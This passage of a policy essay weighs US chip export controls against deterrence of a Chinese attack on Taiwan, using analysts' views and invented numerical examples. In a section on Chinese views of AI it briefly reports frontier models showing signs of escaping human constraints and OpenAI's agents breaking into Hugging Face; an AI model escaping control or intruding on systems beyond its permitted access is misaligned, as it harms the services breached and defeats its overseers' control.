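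The agencies expect Beijing to consider the readiness of China's forces, Taiwan's politics, and whether the United States would intervene, according to *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (Yang, 2026). The wording leaves room for other factors, but the list does not include chips.

In a Reuters report of 1 October 2026, American officials called an invasion before 2028 unlikely. *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term Seem to Be Diminishing* (Strom, 2026) quotes the report, whose sources cited delays from Xi's purge of corrupt officers and Beijing's hope that Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a friendlier government. They also thought the wars in Ukraine and Iran had taught Beijing that any attack would have to be quick.

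There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) recalls that only months earlier the Pentagon had said China was preparing to be able to win a fight over Taiwan by 2027 and was refining options to take the island by "brute force". Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, told Fox News that intentions can change overnight and that China's military spending matters more. Both judgements also concern an invasion. A strike on the fabs or a blockade needs far less preparation, and the controls could matter most for those attacks.

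### Rare earths and other economic weapons

Beijing has responded to the controls themselves with economic measures, sometimes very quickly. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to China. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

Beijing's clearest response came in autumn 2025. At the end of September Washington extended its export restrictions to companies owned by listed Chinese firms. Within two weeks Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China processes most of the world's supply. The rules covered the technology for refining the metals and foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers chips made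 in Taiwan. They also provided for case-by-case review of exports used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. This would have given Beijing some influence over TSMC's fabs without using force.

On 30 October Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year, as Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reports in Greek. Economic retaliation had thus led to the suspension of an American export restriction within about a month. The argument would lead one to expect this kind of timing from military pressure, and the episode shows that Beijing has a less drastic response that works.

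Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that China's economic leverage may shrink over time, presumably as other countries open their own mines and refineries. If it did, military options would look relatively better to Beijing. For now, Beijing also uses the same economic tools in disputes over Taiwan itself. In February 2026, during a row over the Japanese prime minister's remark that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, it restricted exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan Detects 30 PLA Aircraft, 6 Vessels; 22 Cross Median Line*.

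Beijing's slower response has been to fund Chinese chipmakers. The state's main chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in May 2024, slightly more than in its first two phases combined. Beijing set up the fund in 2014, well before the controls, but the controls made the policy more urgent.

### What Xi asked of Trump

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. The first two meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

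Xi's main demand to Trump in Shenzhen was that the United States "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in relations. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that Beijing's account of the meeting left out chip controls and rare earths. Trump repeated the usual American formula that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* explains that Beijing would have preferred the stronger word "opposes".

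China and the US were still in dispute over chips. The state-run Global Times (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* that China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to the new rule. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should hold off on reimposing its rare-earth restrictions, because reimposing them would wreck the truce.

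In public, Xi treated Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty and left chips to his trade officials. He may have linked the two in private. But Beijing is still bargaining over the controls, so it presumably expects to gain something, which gives it a reason to keep the peace.

### How decisive Chinese leaders think AI is

Chinese leaders would have a strong denial motive only if they expected AI to settle the balance of power. In an essay dated 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qing Yuan writes that AI is profoundly reshaping the international balance of power. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, is about the challenges of governing AI globally. It also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

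Qing Yuan also complains that "individual countries" have imposed round after round of unilateral export controls. The essay says these controls widen the gap between rich and poor countries and reduce trust between the great powers, which makes it harder to cooperate on military AI. It recommends starting with uncontroversial projects such as disaster relief and working through the United Nations. It does not mention Taiwan or TSMC, or suggest that China faces a deadline.

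*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the passage on human survival the strongest language of its kind in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. An earlier article on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (Zhong Yan 2026), about who is to blame if AI escapes control, responded calmly to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. It concluded that the answer was faster governance and certainly not a refusal to develop AI.

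Believing that AI is dangerous is different from believing that whoever leads will dominate. Fear of losing control of AI gives Beijing a reason to want everyone, including the Americans, to slow down, and in principle that could become a reason to cut off their chip supply. But Beijing has treated foreign calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to Mint's *AI race*. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that American companies worry about.

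Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggested in 2025 that Beijing might be betting that excitement about human-level AI was overblown, pointing to its focus on using AI in robots and other applications. Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases fits this reading, since a government that expected the next two or three years of computing power to decide the contest would have little reason to turn away hundreds of thousands of H200s. This policy could also mean that Chinese leaders care a great deal about AI but expect a long race, in which having their own chip industry matters more than having the most chips now. On either reading, they would see fairly little gain in stopping TSMC soon.

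Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warned that rapid progress in American laboratories, combined with tighter controls and heated rhetoric in Washington, could force Chinese leaders to reconsider those views. American models have since improved greatly, and the November rule has tightened the controls further. The *Qiushi* essay may be an early sign that Chinese leaders are reconsidering, but its proposals are all diplomatic.

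## What policies could restore the deterrent

Washington could give Beijing more to lose by letting China buy chips again, or it could make an attack less rewarding or less likely to succeed. Selling chips raises the access share and weakens the denial motive, but it also strengthens China's armed forces, which raises *p*, Beijing's chance of winning. People who agree about the danger to Taiwan can therefore disagree about what to do.

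The table gives the likely direction of each effect, compared with the rules in force since November 2026.

| Policy | Access share | Denial motive | Chinese military power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the best chips, block equipment | Much higher | Much weaker | Higher |
| Keep the full cut-off | Stays low | Stays strong | Held back |
| License phone and car chips | Higher, except for AI chips | Slightly weaker | Little change |
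| Sell a capped number of older AI chips | Somewhat higher, if Beijing lets them in | Somewhat weaker | Somewhat higher |
| Rent out computing power | Higher | Weaker | Higher, but Washington can reverse it |
| Promise access in return for peace | Higher later | Weaker later | Higher later |
| Move production out of Taiwan | No change | Weaker | No change |
| Strengthen Taiwan's defences | No change | Little change | Partly offset |

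### Thompson's plan to end the chip ban

In Stratechery in February 2025, Ben Thompson set out the fullest plan for making China dependent on Taiwan again. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let TSMC make chips for all of them, including Huawei. Washington could offer this as part of a wider agreement with Beijing, and would also close the loopholes through which Chinese foundries still buy Western chipmaking machines.

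The chip sales would raise the access share. The equipment ban would keep *V*, the value of TSMC's chips to China, high by holding back the foundries that might make substitutes. Thompson expected Huawei to keep ordering from SMIC, but in smaller amounts and with less urgency.

He acknowledged that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI". But he thought DeepSeek's success had already cast doubt on how far the controls could hold China back. He also wanted the dependence to last only until the United States could make enough chips itself.

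In the invented example used earlier for the denial motive, an attack would narrow the American lead unless China were already getting at least 25 units of computing power a year from TSMC. At 25 units, the peacetime lead would be down to 4 to 1, the same as after an attack. To remove the motive through sales alone, Washington would therefore have to give up as much of its lead as an attack would have destroyed. That could still be worthwhile, since a war would be far worse than losing a lead in AI, but Washington would give up that part of its lead for certain to avoid a war that might never come.

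### The argument for keeping China on American technology

Trump administration officials and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, support selling chips for a different reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the H200 policy in similar terms, saying controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

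Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. In remarks to House members two days earlier, he compared AI with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks Washington let China take the lead. International Business Times UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake* reports his argument that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its products before selling them abroad.

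Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Most AI programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software, and switching takes time and money for a company that has built its systems on CUDA. Each Chinese company that moves to Huawei's chips makes Huawei's software better for the next one.

Selling Nvidia's chips to China raises its stake in Taiwan only because TSMC makes them there, and letting TSMC make Huawei's chips would have the same effect. If Nvidia's production moved to Arizona, an attack on Taiwan would no longer stop it, but China would still expect to lose the chips because Washington would almost certainly cut off sales during a war.

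Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 controls, doubts that Huawei can use its protected market as Huang fears. He told ChinaTalk that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet even Chinese demand, which is growing faster than Huawei's output. He also pointed out that if Washington allows sales of chips only slightly better than China's best, American companies have an incentive to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are.

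### Whether dependence can be rebuilt

Chinese companies would probably return to American chips if they could. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each in 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips had more computing power on paper than all the Ascend chips Huawei reportedly planned to make that year.

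Thompson predicted that Huawei's orders would show that it preferred TSMC's chips, whatever its founder said. He may well have been right about what the companies prefer, but the Chinese government decides what they may import. The government's drive for self-sufficiency also began before the controls. In 2019 China's State Council called for the country to make 80% of the chips it needs by 2030. In a 2020 speech Xi Jinping said he wanted foreign supply chains to depend more on China, to deter others from cutting it off.

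McGuire thought in 2025 that Beijing was rejecting Nvidia's weaker chips to bargain for better ones. He noted that Beijing could guarantee buyers for every Chinese AI chip and still let Nvidia's in. Beijing also kept out most H200s, although they are much better than the chips he was discussing. That counts against his explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Washington has never offered Nvidia's best chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Washington refused Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips and that the H200 is now two generations behind the newest.

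Washington could probably achieve at most the arrangement McGuire described, in which China buys foreign chips to fill the gap left by its own industry. That would raise the access share for as long as the gap lasted. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief by the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that restoring China's dependence on Taiwan may be impossible once Chinese foundries can make state-of-the-art chips. They are still well short of that, so renewed sales could work for some years, but the effect would shrink as the foundries improved.

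### The case for keeping the cut-off

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave the official reasoning in September 2022, weeks before the first broad controls. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

McGuire gave ChinaTalk three military reasons for this:

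- AI could take over planning and logistics. American forces are unusually good at moving fuel, aircraft and munitions around the world, and China could erode that advantage by automating the same work.
- AI could help hackers find weaknesses and plant malicious software during a war.
- Thousands of drones working together would each need to run AI models constantly, either on board or through large data centres.

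He also argues that Washington cannot sell chips for civilian use only, because China's AI chips form a single pool. If Nvidia's chips run shopping and video apps, more of Huawei's are available to the army.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports chip controls because of the speed of AI progress. In early 2025 he suggested that extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and bring great military advantages to whichever country had it. Even if China copies the best models, its chip supply limits how many copies it can run. By December 2026 he still held that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

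ICLE sees the disagreement between Amodei and Thompson as mainly about timing. If AI transforms military power within a few years, China will not have replaced the missing chips by then, and the controls will have worked. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry, and the controls will have reduced American companies' sales and Taiwan's protection. AI has improved so fast since the brief came out that Amodei's position looks stronger now.

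But fast progress also strengthens the denial motive. An American lead in military AI could deter China once American forces are using the technology, because Beijing would expect to lose a war. Until then, the prospect of that lead gives Beijing a reason to act early. The cut-off is therefore most dangerous if AI becomes decisive just slowly enough for Beijing to anticipate it and act first.

McGuire thinks the added risk of war is small in any case. He says Beijing looks mainly at military readiness, politics and what the United States would do, and already knows that attacking Taiwan would bring huge economic costs.

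The earlier worked example lets us compare the military benefit of the controls with the harm they do to deterrence. The controls reduced the chips that China would lose in an attack by 70 units, from 90 to 20. They could make up for this by lowering China's chance of winning. Suppose Beijing thinks it has an even chance of winning and was barely deterred before the controls.

| Other costs of the attack (*W*) | Gain from success (*G*) at which Beijing is just deterred | Fall in the chance of winning that offsets the controls |
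|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4,180 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 200 | 580 | 12 percentage points |

In a major war, the controls need to reduce China's chance of victory only slightly to offset their drawbacks. In a limited blockade, where the other costs are lower, they need to reduce it far more, and advanced AI probably matters less to a blockade than to an invasion. The calculation leaves out the denial motive, which would raise both required reductions.

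The cut-off is also incomplete. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. To the extent that Chinese laboratories still get these chips, the military benefit of the controls is smaller than it appears.

### Licensing phone and car chips

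Washington could restore much of China's stake in Taiwan without selling China any AI chips. If BIS licensed the phone and car processors that Chinese companies design, the access share for leading-edge chips other than AI chips could return to more than three quarters, compared with about half if BIS refused every licence. These processors are far less useful to China's armed forces than data-centre chips, and a halt in their supply would close factories within weeks.

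One objection is that a Chinese customer can lie about what a chip is for, as the Sophgo case showed, so BIS would need to check designs and packaging carefully. McGuire also objects that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full and that American companies would take the capacity Xiaomi uses. He would rather see Chinese companies buy American processors than design their own. This makes little difference to Taiwan's protection, because TSMC would make the chips either way.

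### Selling a capped number of older AI chips

The January 2026 policy on the H200, which allows capped sales of an older chip, is a compromise between Thompson and Amodei.

If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong over a year, they would meet about 20% of China's demand for AI chips, at a price of roughly $25,000 each. With smuggled chips, the access share would be about 25%. In the invented example, China would then get 11 units a year instead of 5, and the American lead after two years of peace would be 6.4 to 1 instead of 8.6 to 1. An attack would still narrow the lead to 4 to 1, so the denial motive would weaken but not disappear.

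A single large delivery does little to deter an attack, because the chips would keep working in China afterward. By attacking, Beijing would risk losing only the shipments it still expects to receive. A regular schedule of sales would therefore deter more than the same number of chips sold at once. Trump came close to offering such a schedule in November 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told Fox News Chinese buyers might get Blackwell chips after another two or three years, by which time newer models will have overtaken them.

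### Renting out computing power

McGuire sees an advantage in renting computing power to China rather than selling it chips, because Washington could shut off rented access at the start of a conflict, while chips already in China would stay under Beijing's control. For each unit of computing power, Beijing therefore stands to lose more by attacking if it rents than if it buys. Renting also weakens the motive to attack in order to deny rivals computing power, because China's own would fall too.

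Renting chips still helps China in peacetime. A company could train a model on rented chips and then run it for the army on Chinese hardware. McGuire himself said that whether such access is a good idea is a separate question. Beijing might also limit renting, as it has limited imports.

The November 2026 rule restricts the rental of chips in foreign data centres. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that the Chinese technology industry had come to depend on renting them. If so, by restricting rental now, Washington has given up some of the pressure it could have applied in a crisis.

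### Holding restrictions in reserve

The United States can threaten to cut off only what its companies still sell. McGuire proposed such a threat during the dispute over rare earths, when American carmakers feared they would have to shut down for lack of Chinese magnets. Many cars made by BYD, China's largest electric carmaker, use 4-nanometre chips in their driver-assistance systems. Washington could have told Beijing that BYD would get no more of these chips until China resumed magnet exports, and both governments could then have lifted their restrictions together. He would have kept the AI controls out of the bargain.

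Washington could make the same kind of threat over Taiwan, and could easily carry it out by withdrawing export licences. A company that needs a licence for each order knows exactly what it would lose. But if BIS withdrew licences often or for unrelated reasons, Chinese companies would stop counting on them, and the threat would lose its force.

In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls for a "jet-engine strategy" of controlling chipmaking tools and their components instead of finished chips. Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA buy power supplies, vacuum systems, magnets and other parts from American, Japanese and European firms. If those firms stopped selling, China would find it harder to build its own chipmaking machines and would have to keep importing chips.

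Pottinger would let China buy chips but keep it from dominating their supply and cutting off everyone else. He compares this to letting China import oil without letting it become OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. He would still keep chips out of Chinese weapons and supercomputers, so his plan would leave the access share for AI chips low. He would also extend equipment controls to chips as old as 28 nanometres, which Thompson's plan does not single out. He doubts that Beijing fears a silicon shield today, but hopes that China's continued dependence would make Xi less optimistic about surviving the economic shock of a war.

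The strategy needs cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and others. ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales in China, so the Dutch would give up a great deal. Pottinger himself says export controls usually delay a country's progress without stopping it. The delay is also less useful for mature chips than when he wrote, because China has since built many more of the plants he wanted to prevent.

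Beijing can also retaliate against tighter controls. Pottinger recommended extending American restrictions to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already subject to them. Washington did so in September 2025 but suspended the rule within weeks, after China restricted rare earth exports. To keep any tighter equipment controls in place, Washington would need to withstand similar retaliation.

### Promising access in return for peace

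Washington could also tie the controls to Beijing's conduct towards Taiwan. It might agree to allow sales of AI chips of a certain age each year as long as China did not blockade or attack the island.

Such a promise would begin to strengthen deterrence before any chips arrived, and so before China's armed forces gained anything from them. In the earlier example, China had 20% of the chips it wanted and saw a 30% chance of returning to 90%, so it expected peace to bring it 41% of them on average. If a credible offer raised that chance to 60%, it would expect 62%.

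It would be hard to make Beijing believe a US promise about Taiwan, which would have to hold for years, when Washington has reversed its policy on the H20 and the H200 within months. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump has had less room to keep his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. A law would last longer than a president's promise, but few in Congress want to pass one that offers China chips.

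Beijing also calls Taiwan an internal matter, so it could hardly sign an agreement that made its chip supply depend on how it treats the island. The two governments could instead reach an unspoken understanding in which BIS issued more licences in quiet years. A blockade would clearly violate it, but they would have to guess whether coast guard inspections or a large exercise did.

The offer also conflicts with the official reason for the controls. If Washington thinks AI chips would make China's army more dangerous, years of peace don't remove that danger, and the chips might help China win a later war. The offer fits best with chips that Washington considers safe to sell anyway.

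### Moving production out of Taiwan

Making more chips outside Taiwan would weaken the denial motive without giving China any. In the example, an attack would stop narrowing the American lead once the United States got 57 of its 100 new units a year from outside Taiwan. Because TSMC's Arizona plant still sends its AI dies to Taiwan for packaging, the United States should prioritize building packaging plants at home over more fabs.

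Thompson proposed that the government speed this up by subsidising new American plants for mature chips and Nvidia chips made in Intel's factories. If Nvidia refused to use those factories, the government would buy Intel's AI chips and let start-ups use them free. It would also arrange for Intel to pass its processor business to Broadcom or Qualcomm at a nominal price, in return for guaranteed orders for Intel's factories.

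He rejected the idea, then circulating in Washington, that TSMC should take over Intel's factories. Each company lays out its production lines differently and tunes its chemicals and machines to its own process, so TSMC would in effect have to rebuild the plants.

Moving production gives other countries less reason to defend Taiwan, which could make an attack look less risky to Beijing even as the denial motive shrinks. It also gives Beijing a reason to attack before the new plants are ready. A government could limit this second risk by not tightening the chip controls sharply while the American plants are unfinished.

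### Deterrence without chips

Pottinger calls military strength, and the will to use it, a core part of deterring China. Better defences for Taiwan lower China's chance of winning and raise its losses, whatever happens to the chip trade. The table above suggests that lowering China's chance of winning by a couple of percentage points could outweigh the controls' entire effect on a decision to invade.

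Defences against a landing would do less to stop missiles aimed at the fabs. To deter such an attack, Washington could threaten to cut SMIC off from foreign parts and, if necessary, to put its plants out of action. It could make this threat now. In the example, if China lost its own production as well, it would lose more than half of the ground it gained on the United States by stopping TSMC.

Taiwan could also strengthen what remains of the silicon shield by storing more fuel, which would require no change in American rules. In a quarantine, the island might run out of natural gas before Chinese businesses ran out of the Taiwanese chips they still buy. If Taiwan could hold out for three months, it would still be resisting when Chinese factories started to close.

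### Which way policy moved in 2026

Washington loosened its export controls in January with its policy on the H200, then tightened them in November with a new rule. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and repeated that Washington wants the world to adopt American technology, but it did not mention Taiwan.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Huang, who had resigned days earlier over his personal conduct, has since returned as chief executive and still argues for selling to China.

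Congress wants to go further. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that at the 3 December hearing the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips reaching China that the "door must be slammed shut", and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was just as critical. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the main bills. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking tools.

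Secretary of State Marco Rubio also supports strict equipment controls. He told senators in June that America's lead in AI "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Equipment controls are the only measure that Thompson, Pottinger, McGuire and Amodei all agree on.

The year's other changes did more to weaken deterrence. The November rule restricts phone and car chips, which gave China the most to lose at the least military risk. It also restricts rented computing power, which Washington could most easily have cut off in a crisis. BIS can still undo much of this by granting licences. Writing the restrictions into law would make that harder and leave Washington with little to offer Beijing in return for restraint over Taiwan.
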